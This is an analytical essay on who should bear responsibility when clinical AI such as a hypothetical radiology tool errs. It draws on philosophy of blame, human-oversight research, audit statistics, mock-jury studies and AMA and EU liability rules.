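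These conditions protect commanders who could have done little. In 2018, the court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed murder and rape in the Central African Republic. One of their reasons was that the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate his troops from another country.

British ministers answer to Parliament under a less demanding rule. The home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, set it out in 1954, after officials mishandled a dispute over farmland at Crichel Down in Dorset. A minister need not defend an official's action that he disapproves of and did not know about, but he must still tell Parliament what went wrong. Ministers therefore answer for work they have not inspected, often without taking the blame for it. This duty can become a formality. After prisoners escaped from Parkhurst in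 1995, the home secretary, Michael Howard, answered Parliament's questions but treated the failures as operational and dismissed the head of the Prison Service.

Commanders and ministers can answer for many acts without examining each one. But a commander can train and discipline his troops, and a minister can order an inquiry, read the files and change the rules. A radiologist usually cannot inspect the developer's data, change the warning threshold or withdraw the software. Soldiers and officials can also explain their own actions and answer for them, which software cannot do.

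Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, build on this kind of hierarchy. They describe a civil service in which officials give up some discretion and in return carry little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules, while a chain of human accountability runs up to elected representatives. They want public bodies to preserve that chain when they adopt AI. But they also require that staff who use an AI system can verify that it is working correctly, so even on their account a clear line of responsibility is not enough.

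### Relying on what one cannot check

Doctors rely on laboratory tests whose chemistry they cannot explain, and patients still hold them responsible for the treatment that follows. Few people think doctors should run the tests themselves, and those who hold the signer responsible see no reason to treat AI differently.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued more generally in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a person can rationally accept a claim she cannot assess if she has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it. He added that insisting on thinking for oneself would often be less rational. He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. If each author could rely only on evidence he had personally checked, none would be entitled to believe the result.

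Doctors can place this trust in laboratory tests partly because of checks they never see. In the United States, federal rules require laboratories to verify the accuracy of all but the simplest tests before reporting patients' results. An outside body also sends laboratories samples whose correct values it knows, typically five at a time, three times a year. Staff must handle these samples like any patient's, so the samples work much like seeded errors. A laboratory director is responsible for the quality of the results, and the doctor is responsible for ordering the right test and using the result sensibly.

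REDMOD already has part of this, because its developers have published error rates. A radiologist who knows those rates has better grounds for relying on it than one who has only the vendor's assurances. But the rates at her hospital may differ, especially if its scanners or patients do. Unless somebody there keeps measuring them and answers for the results, she lacks the support that a doctor gets from the laboratory. If she has that support, the comparison justifies her in using the warning, but not a form on which she certifies that the warning is correct, because doctors do not certify the laboratory's chemistry.

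Hardwig's argument applies less well to AI. A doctor who relies on a human expert can suppose that someone has good reasons for the particular conclusion, but with REDMOD there may be nobody who does. The developers know how often its warnings are right, but not why it warned about this man. A good track record can be enough to make relying on the software rational, as it can with a weather forecast. Hardwig, however, was arguing about what it is reasonable to believe, not about who is responsible. If the radiologist was right to defer and the software was wrong, her good reasons for deferring are an excuse, so the stronger the argument from dependence is, the harder it is to blame her.

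### The incentive to refuse

The last argument is about the effects of holding the signer responsible. A doctor who knows that she will answer for any harm should refuse to sign for an unproven system, and a hospital whose doctors refuse will have to find a better one. Honoré argues more generally that people have a motive to get things right only if they receive the credit and discredit. On this argument, making the signer responsible protects patients even if she cannot judge any individual output, as long as she can judge whether the system is good enough to sign for.

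Whether the argument works depends on what the signer knows and what refusing would cost her. Suppose that answering for a serious error would cost a doctor £100,000 in damages, lost time and reputation. If a sound system leads to such an error in one case in 1,000 and an unsound system in one in 100, signing costs her an average of £100 per case for the sound system and £1,000 for the unsound one. If refusing costs her £300 per case in extra work and friction with her managers, she will sign for the sound system and refuse the unsound one, as the argument predicts.

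If she cannot tell which system she has and thinks both are equally likely, signing costs her £550 on average. When refusing costs £300, she refuses both, and patients lose a good system. If her managers raise the cost of refusing to £700, she signs for both. The threat of liability is the same throughout, but it cannot make her more selective without information about the system. If refusing costs more than £1,000, she will sign even for a system she knows is unsound.

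Liability can also change which mistakes a radiologist makes. A missed cancer is more likely to bring a lawsuit than an unnecessary scan, so a radiologist who fears being sued might follow every warning, even though most are false. That may be the right policy if a missed cancer is bad enough, but the hospital could adopt it openly without threatening her with liability.

The incentive argument is strongest for the people who choose the system. The head of a radiology department can ask for the software's test results, try it locally and decline to buy it. A radiologist on a night shift, with a queue of scans and a system already installed, can do little of this.

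### What her signature still commits her to

If a radiologist reports a patient's scan as normal and he later develops cancer, she is still a cause of the delay in diagnosis. It was her job to read the scan carefully, and she owes him an account of her decision. Making her pay when she was not at fault would need a separate justification, such as compensating the patient quickly, and the hospital could usually do that more easily.

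She cannot be blamed for failing to recognise that the warning was true, because she had no way to tell. She can still be at fault for other reasons, for example if she overlooked weight loss in his records, or dismissed the warning without considering how often the software finds cancers that radiologists miss. She can also be at fault if she kept using a system she knew was failing when she could safely have refused. And if the form she signed said she had verified the software's result, she was wrong to sign it even if the result was correct.

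## The view that a signature without the ability to judge is empty

Many philosophers and critics of AI policy deny that a signature is enough to make someone responsible. They agree that a radiologist should read each scan carefully and explain her decisions. But if she cannot tell REDMOD's true warnings from its false ones, they argue, she does not deserve blame for misjudging one, and making her sign does nothing for her patients. The argument has four steps:

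1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what happened and knew enough about what she was doing.
2. A reviewer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones does not know enough to deserve blame for approving a wrong one.
3. So it is unjust to blame her for approving it.
4. Her approval does not stop wrong outputs either, so naming her as the responsible person protects no one.

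Steps 1 to 3 concern fairness to the reviewer, and step 4 concerns everyone else's safety. A reviewer can deserve blame even though her review protects nobody, as when she is able to judge outputs but never opens the file.

### Control and knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains the knowledge condition with the example of John, who presses a button on a gym wall. The button starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, and the mistake was not his fault, he seems blameless. The article lists four things he may need to be aware of before he deserves blame: what he is doing, why it matters morally, what could follow from it, and what else he could do.

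A radiologist who dismisses a true warning is aware of most of this. She knows that a missed cancer can kill and that she could order more tests, but she doesn't know that this warning is true. An opponent could therefore attack step 2 by saying that she knows enough, because she knows she might be wrong. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that people should hold back when they are unsure whether an action is permissible, and that they can deserve blame for going ahead even if their uncertainty is not their fault.

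This objection works when one option is clearly safer, such as looking up a drug dose before giving it. The radiologist has no clearly safer option, because she could harm her patient either by following the warning or by dismissing it.

In John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential account of the control condition, a person has the control that responsibility requires if her action came from a decision process that was her own and that responds to reasons, even if she could not have acted differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* contrasts this with hypnosis, since a hypnotised person would do the same thing whatever reasons there were against it. Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, distinguish recognising a reason from acting on it, and they set a higher standard for recognition. A responsible person need not notice every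 good reason, but the reasons she does notice should form an intelligible pattern. If she accepts one reason as sufficient, for example, she should accept a stronger one too.

If a reviewer overrides right and wrong outputs equally often, her decisions do not respond to the reason that matters most, which is whether the output is correct. They may still respond to other reasons, as when she refuses to sign a report with the wrong name on it. Fischer and Ravizza's account therefore seems to support a narrower conclusion than "empty" suggests, namely that she is responsible for signing and for how she treated the evidence she could see, but not for failing to respond to a reason she could not recognise.

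### Harms with nobody to blame

If the reviewer is not to blame for a wrong output, perhaps nobody is. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that this will happen increasingly often with machines that learn. An ordinary machine has a manual that describes how it will behave. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, and if the machine behaves in some other way, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings while in use.

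Another of Matthias's examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images. He considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but rejects this in a footnote because the system is meant for places without experts. If every machine could have an expert, he writes, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". Hospitals with plenty of experts now have a reason to want such systems, since software like REDMOD can find cancers that the experts miss. This makes his problem harder to solve, because a hospital can have an expert who still cannot verify the result.

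The gap may be smaller than Matthias suggests. A developer who cannot predict a particular output can still know how often the outputs are wrong. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without advertising its dangers. He also accepts that some ordinary accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, society bears the cost without blaming anyone.

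Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that armies should not use weapons that choose their own targets, because a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for the deaths in it. If such a weapon did something that would normally be a war crime, he thinks no one could fairly be held responsible, whether its designers, the officer who ordered its use or the machine itself. Matthias, by contrast, thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic.

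Sparrow's conclusion depends on a principle about war, and medicine has no obvious equivalent. Patients often accept treatments that may harm them without anyone being at fault. A responsibility gap would not by itself make it wrong for a hospital to use REDMOD, but the hospital should then tell patients about the gap instead of using a radiologist's signature to hide it.

Others have tried to prevent the gap by asking for "meaningful human control". *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* explains that they add "meaningful" because a person can do little to supervise a system that works far faster and on a far larger scale than she does. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts Fischer and Ravizza's account to systems made up of people and machines, and proposes two necessary conditions for such control.

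The first is tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to change with the relevant facts and with the moral reasons of the relevant people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an algorithm that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It classified familiar pictures correctly, but it was tracking the wrong feature and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

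The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and how it may affect the world, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Programmers might know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group then has only half of the understanding that tracing requires. A hospital could easily end up in the same position, with developers who know the error rates and a radiologist who knows only that she will have to answer for the errors.

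Neither condition requires the last person in the chain to understand the system. If the head of radiology knew how REDMOD performs and accepted responsibility for using it, the hospital could meet the tracing condition even though no radiologist can judge an individual warning. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good results. A commander who uses a weapon in an unlawful attack because they know it cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers has control of it and is to blame.

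### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human protects the system by taking the blame, and Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) note in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that this can keep a faulty system in place. Suppose a hospital investigates a missed cancer, records it as the radiologist's error and sends her for retraining. If the real cause was a badly chosen warning threshold, the next radiologist will make the same mistake.

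Ben Green (2022) makes a related argument about governments after examining 41 policy documents from around the world that call for human oversight of algorithms. In Chiodo and colleagues' summary, these policies generally don't fix the flaws of controversial algorithms, but make the algorithms seem legitimate and shield the agencies and vendors behind them. For example, an agency with unreliable risk scores can tell its critics that a human always makes the final decision. Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before a policy relies on them to do it.

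*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out an irony that Green and others have noticed. Organisations often adopt AI because they hope it will decide better than their human experts, then ask those same experts to catch its mistakes. But the paper also cites cases in which operators did identify a machine's errors, and describes the research on oversight as mixed.

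Elish and Green give a reason to think that an uninformed signature can be worse than useless, because it takes pressure off the people who could fix the system. But this depends on how the institution behaves, not only on the reviewer's ignorance. If the hospital sent every missed cancer to the developer, and the developer used those cases to improve the software, the radiologist's reports would help later patients even though she had caught nothing herself. She might also notice that a scan belongs to the wrong patient. Step 4 is therefore too strong as it stands, because her signature may still be useful even though it gives no protection against the errors she cannot detect.

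### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How she might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the system or its effects | Her stop button does not work, or her organisation ignores her overrides |
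| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | She cannot see the evidence that an output is wrong |
| Self-control | The ability to make a decision and carry it out | The work is so dull that nobody could stay attentive |
| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce the risk | She is prejudiced and overrides fair outputs |

They define moral responsibility by the first three conditions, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also has the right intentions. A racist who overrides a university admissions system whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly is morally responsible for the overrides but is not an effective overseer. The radiologist has good intentions, self-control and the power to dismiss a warning, but she lacks epistemic access to the texture pattern. On this account, she is neither an effective overseer of REDMOD's warnings nor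 morally responsible for failing to recognise a true one.

This result follows from a definition, so it will not persuade someone who thinks people can be answerable without being at fault. But if an institution accepts the definition and admits that its reviewers lack epistemic access, it cannot consistently blame them for the errors they miss. The conditions can also be met to different degrees. An overseer needs enough knowledge for her particular task, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much is enough.

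How much causal power a reviewer has depends partly on when the system asks for her input. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a route planner. It could offer the driver a single route, so that she can only accept it or stop the process, or it could let her choose among several. It could also ask her about the journey while it is planning, and perhaps end up suggesting the train. Chiodo and colleagues favour this third design because it gives people more chances to notice problems and use their own judgement. But asking a radiologist more often about a pattern she cannot see would not help her.

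Sterz and colleagues list accountability as both a help and a hindrance. Overseers who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. But if they have to file a report every time they override the system and have no good explanation for an override, they may approve an output they believe is wrong. This is a problem for the argument that holding the signer responsible gives her a reason to be careful, since the easiest way to protect herself may be to agree with the machine.

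### An experiment on restricted choices

Removing dangerous options from an overseer's screen could make a system safer, but it also gives the overseer less control. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. They analysed data from 274 people recruited online to monitor a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

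A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants had six, four, two or only one action left to choose from. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash. They then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

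Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, and there was no significant difference among those three groups. Those with one action also gave lower ratings for how much they thought they had caused the crash and how well they thought they had understood it. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. The findings on the AI system's responsibility are less clear, because the abstract reports no change but the analysis found a difference between the groups with one and six actions.

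Restricting people's choices improved their decisions only when it left them one action, and so no real choice. That group decided faster and more accurately than the others, but people with two actions did no better than people with six. Other designs may work better. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system offers a set of answers very likely to contain the right one, and a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, this made final decisions more accurate than letting people choose freely.

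Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening an overseer's sense of responsibility, provided that she keeps a meaningful choice. But in the last round, participants' sense of responsibility seems to have depended on how much choice they appeared to have rather than how much they really had. Nobody in any group could have prevented that crash, yet people with six actions felt more responsible than people with one.

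A hospital could therefore make a radiologist feel responsible by giving her more buttons, even if none of them helped her avoid errors. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". The participants had no relevant expertise, and the experiment measured how responsible they felt for a simulated crash. It doesn't show whether they *were* responsible, or whether outsiders would blame them, a question researchers have studied with mock juries.

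### When ignorance is her own fault

The main reply to the four-step argument is that people are sometimes to blame for their own ignorance. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car by the time he crashes, but he is to blame because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves a person unaware that her later conduct is wrong. If John had thrown away the gym's operating booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, he could be to blame for Mary's injury after all. That blame would derive from his blame for the earlier choice.

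The reply succeeds when a doctor chose an untested tool. Suppose a radiologist who owns a private clinic buys a cancer-detection program because it is cheap. The vendor has published no test results, and she neither asks for any nor tries the program on old scans with known outcomes. A year later it clears a patient who has cancer, and she signs the report. She could not have recognised the error that day, but she had full control over the purchase and knew that patients would depend on the program.

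Whether she is to blame for the missed cancer still depends on what a proper check would have shown. Testing would have told her how often the program was wrong, but it would not have enabled her to spot the error in this patient's scan. If the results would have been poor enough to stop her buying the program, her failure to test contributed to the missed cancer, and she is to blame for it. If the program would have passed easily, she would still have bought it and signed the same report, so skipping the test was reckless but did not cause this patient's harm.

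Philosophers disagree about how aware the clinic owner must have been that she was doing wrong to be blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that a person is to blame for ignorance only if it traces back to a moment when she knowingly did wrong. If it never occurred to the clinic owner that software needs testing, they would excuse her unless she had knowingly avoided finding that out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the knowledge condition, this argument would excuse most ordinary wrongdoers, and most philosophers think something in it must be mistaken. William FitzPatrick holds that laziness, overconfidence or a lack of curiosity can be enough for blame, if the person could reasonably have been expected to do better. Others say it is enough that she should and could have known. These more demanding accounts seem right for a professional who buys a diagnostic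 tool, because asking how well it works is an obvious part of the job.

But even they excuse a radiologist whose hospital chose the software, set its threshold and requires her to use it. She did not cause her ignorance, and she could not have seen what the software detects, however careful she was. If the managers bought the software without asking for evidence, the reply applies to them instead.

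Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar division of responsibility in aviation. Before a flight, a pilot should check that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, or have someone else check. If he doesn't, and later cannot avoid a collision, he may be to blame for it. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if the fault was theirs, they are responsible instead. Designers also have a duty not to make the pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult. By the same reasoning, a hospital that wants its radiologists to share responsibility for REDMOD should at least show them how it performs on the hospital's own patients.

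An opponent could say that the radiologist chose to stay in the job. This reply is weak if she would lose a great deal by leaving and other hospitals use similar software. It is stronger if she saw the software fail repeatedly and had a safe way to report it but said nothing, although she would still have an excuse for the early errors.

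## The view that responsibility belongs to those who can test the system

On the third view, responsibility for the system's errors belongs mainly to those who can test it. A radiologist who cannot tell whether one REDMOD warning is true could still learn how often such warnings are true by following enough patients, but she rarely has the time or the data. The developer and the hospital can do this, and a regulator can insist on it. They also choose the software, set its warning threshold and decide when to withdraw it, and those choices depend on error rates rather than on any single scan.

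### Liability for whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the economic argument for this view in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He proposed that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way is to charge the cost of an accident to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

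Suppose a badly set threshold causes one serious error in every 10,000 scans, and each error costs £500,000, an average of £50 per scan. Having a radiologist spend longer on each scan might cost £30 and prevent a tenth of the errors, saving only £5. If the developer spent £2 million finding and correcting the threshold, it would save £50 million over a million scans. Making the radiologist pay for the errors would encourage longer checks that cost more than they save, and would give the developer no reason to correct the threshold.

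In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the test, arguing that liability should fall on the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the comparison. Nobody can make that comparison for an AI system without knowing how often it is wrong.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies Calabresi's principle to AI developers. Htin starts from the Learned Hand formula, which American courts often use to judge negligence. Under the formula, skipping a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. When software detects patterns that no clinician can see, the cost of checking its output "effectively approaches infinity", so skipping the check is arguably not negligent. A developer can pay once for features that make a system easier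 to oversee, and spare every user the expense of coping without them. This argument assumes that such features help people catch errors.

The cheapest cost avoider is sometimes the radiologist or the hospital rather than the developer. A radiologist can notice in seconds that a scan belongs to the wrong patient, and a hospital knows before anyone else that it has replaced its scanners. Under this principle, liability depends on the type of error, and the radiologist is liable only for errors she can see.

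### How many cases an audit needs

The simplest test of a system is a random audit. The auditor draws cases at random, establishes the right answer for each and counts the errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* cases contain no errors is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 300 cases and an error rate of 1%, that chance is about 4.9%. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of error-free cases, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

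| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed if the audit finds no errors | Cases needed if it finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

If an expert needs ten minutes per case, 300 cases take 50 hours and 3,000 take 500 hours. A small hospital might manage 50 hours but probably not 500. A developer or regulator can pool cases from many hospitals, although the pooled result could look good even if the system does badly at one of them.

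A low overall error rate can also hide missed cancers, because so few patients have the disease. To measure missed cancers, the auditor needs scans from patients who had cancer. If 10 in every 1,000 patients scanned have cancer, 300 random scans would include about three cases, and finding 300 cases this way would take about 30,000 scans. Starting with patients already known to have cancer is much quicker, but the auditor then has to measure false warnings separately, on patients without the disease.

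The auditor can check some outputs immediately, for example by looking up a drug dose. To check REDMOD's warnings, a hospital would have to follow its patients for well over a year, including those whose warnings the radiologist dismissed. By then the developer may have released a new version, and the results would apply to software the hospital no longer uses.

Seeded errors, which are mistakes planted on purpose, test the reviewers instead of the system. Suppose a hospital adds 100 reports with known mistakes to ordinary work, and its radiologists catch 40. Their catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%. If they also caught 20 real errors in the same period, the system probably made about 50, assuming they caught 40% of those too. If the planted mistakes are more obvious than real ones, the test will overstate the catch rate and underestimate the system's errors. Planting many mistakes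 also makes errors more common and so easier to catch. The test also needs correct reports, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override them, and the hospital must withdraw the planted mistakes before anyone treats a patient based on them.

A hospital could test its radiologists' use of the REDMOD software on old scans from patients whose outcomes it knows. If the radiologists dismissed true and false warnings equally often, the managers would know that requiring a radiologist's signature did not catch the software's mistakes, and they could no longer say they had relied on it.

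### Testing the software and the people together

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises a proposal by W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, to stop relying on clinicians as the final check on AI. Price thinks most clinicians lack the time or the expertise to evaluate AI recommendations. He wants the FDA and medical organisations to test, before deployment, how systems perform with minimal oversight by clinicians. Experts would then audit random samples from systems in use. Systems that passed the tests could be used in places with few specialists. Until then, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited oversight tasks, with training and support.

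Testing a system at one hospital is not enough. Price gives the example of an algorithm that looked for pneumonia on X-rays. It did well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the first hospital's physical environment. Each hospital therefore needs some local evidence that the system works, but Price notes that smaller and poorer hospitals often lack the staff to collect it and rely on their clinicians instead.

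A test of software working nearly alone also leaves out the people who will use it. When they override the software, they may correct errors or introduce them, so a hospital that keeps its radiologists needs to know how they and the software perform together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish trial that measured this. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software rated the risk on each mammogram, then one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest risk.

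AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual method, with no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which provide a later check on screening accuracy, were 12% less common in the AI group, though chance could explain that difference. In the interim results, the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

The trial did not have to establish whether a radiologist could recognise the software's mistakes. A health service that adopts the same arrangement can point patients to its results, a stronger justification than any single radiologist could offer. But the evidence covers only one arrangement, in a country where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Different software, or a different threshold, might need another trial. Cancers between screenings are also so rare that even a trial of 106,000 women did not settle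 whether AI reduces them.

Someone still has to choose how much of the work to hand over to AI. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* sets out that choice for screening mammography by plotting the share of mammograms that AI removes from the radiologists' caseload against the share of those removed that contain a cancer. It also calculates how much this trade-off would improve if radiologists found more of the cancers in the mammograms they still read. The people who run a screening programme, unlike a radiologist reading one mammogram, can choose a point on such a curve and defend it.

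### What doctors want and what EU law provides

The American Medical Association (AMA) argues that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when so much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Its liability framework, published on 29 October 2026, splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which make one party cover another's losses.

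*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA went further in November and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that resulted. The AMA has in mind cases such as a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, where the physician may be unable to verify the inputs.

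The AMA represents doctors, and its 2023 principles on AI already sought to limit their liability. Its proposal still fits the least-cost principle well for a radiologist whose hospital makes her use REDMOD. It fits less well for the clinic owner who bought an untested program. She may have used it as its maker intended, but she could have asked for evidence more easily than anyone else, and protecting her from liability would remove her reason to do so.

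The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers, including software developers, liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive also requires companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, the patient need only show that a defect, or its role in the harm, is likely. The court then presumes that point unless the developer rebuts it.

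A patient could not win such a case just by showing that the software missed his cancer. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and software whose developer openly reports that it misses 27% of early cancers may be as safe as people were led to expect. The patient would have a much stronger claim if the software missed 27% of cancers in the published tests but 60% at his hospital. Only someone who had measured its performance there could show this.

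The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to deal with problems of proof in fault-based claims, such as a negligence claim against a hospital. It dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer notes that no successor is planned. EU law will therefore help patients more when they sue the developer of a defective system than when they sue a hospital that used a sound system carelessly, even though the hospital may be best placed to discover that the system fails on its patients.

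Htin would keep negligence as the main rule, because strict liability could burden innovation and open-source developers and is poorly suited to products that change after sale. Under Htin's proposal, unexplained harm would create a presumption that the developer was negligent. The developer could rebut the presumption by documenting that it had followed a recognised standard for managing AI risks. This approach would be easier for courts to apply. But a developer can have complete paperwork and a poor product, so the defence would be more convincing if it also required error rates measured where people use the system.

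### Where jurors put the blame

Jurors tend to blame the doctor first. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers argue that responsibility shifts "unduly" to the human operator because people think she controls the technology. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict this pattern.

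Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how AI changes verdicts in a 2025 *NEJM AI* study. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some participants read nothing about AI. Others read that an AI system had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some of this second group also learned the system's error rate.

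The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the brain bleed and lung cancer cases. In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, and half did when the AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% sided with the patient. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% did when the AI had flagged the cancer.

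Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third if participants were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Participants who knew the error rate were also less likely to rule against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI. Bernstein suspects that without this information, people assume AI gets everything right.

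Jurors can reasonably count a dismissed warning against a doctor if such warnings are usually true. If only about one in 27 is true, as in the REDMOD example, dismissing one is weak evidence of carelessness. Jurors cannot know how often a system's warnings are true unless somebody has tested it, so a hospital that measures error rates also protects its staff in court. Bernstein fears that without those figures, radiologists will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves.

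Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up study in which nearly 300 mock jurors, in two groups, considered the same brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when she had reviewed it twice, although in both cases she missed the bleed and the patient suffered the same harm. A second review may well catch some errors, but if she cannot see the pattern, it would help her in court without improving the diagnosis.

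Treatment advice produces a milder version of the same pressure. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). The new study's final sample had 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. It included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on her chemotherapy dose.

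When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. On a seven-point scale, the American average was 5.45 for accepting and 4.74 for rejecting. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting were about equal. So rejecting AI advice counted against the doctor only when the advice matched ordinary practice, and departing from ordinary practice would have been hard for her to defend even without AI.

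All these studies used short written cases, without lawyers, live witnesses or jury deliberation, so they are better evidence of how people react to AI than of how many lawsuits doctors would lose.

### Penalties for human backup that isn't real

Companies can also agree on penalties in advance. Bauer models a company that sells AI-produced work and promises that capable people will step in when the AI fails. The client can see that the company has assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person could rescue the work. The company can make its promise believable by pledging to pay if the work fails. In this model, the penalty falls on the company, not the individual overseer.

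The pledge has to exceed the client's loss, because the client cannot always prove that the work failed. If the loss is *v* and the chance of proving a failure is *q*, the pledge must be at least *v*/*q*. For a loss of €100,000 and an 85% chance of proof, this is about €118,000. The chance of proof falls if the client checks the work with an AI system built on the same model as the system that did the work, since both may make the same mistake. If it fell to 59.5%, the pledge would need to be about €168,000.

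Bauer concludes from this that, unless every failure can be proved, a pledge cannot serve its purpose where courts enforce it only up to the actual loss, as American courts largely do. English courts can enforce a larger sum if it is proportionate to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that keeping capable people available could count as such an interest, although he knows of no court that has said so.

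Expectations in the model then become self-fulfilling. If companies expect courts to enforce large pledges, the pledges work, and courts see real human backup worth protecting. No pledge is convincing when companies expect to pay only compensation, so courts see nothing to protect. In Bauer's version of the English market, the line between these outcomes is a pledge of 1.77 times the loss. If insurers withdrew cover for long enough, and companies could not credibly promise that much without it, the market would settle at paying only compensation and would not recover when the insurers returned.

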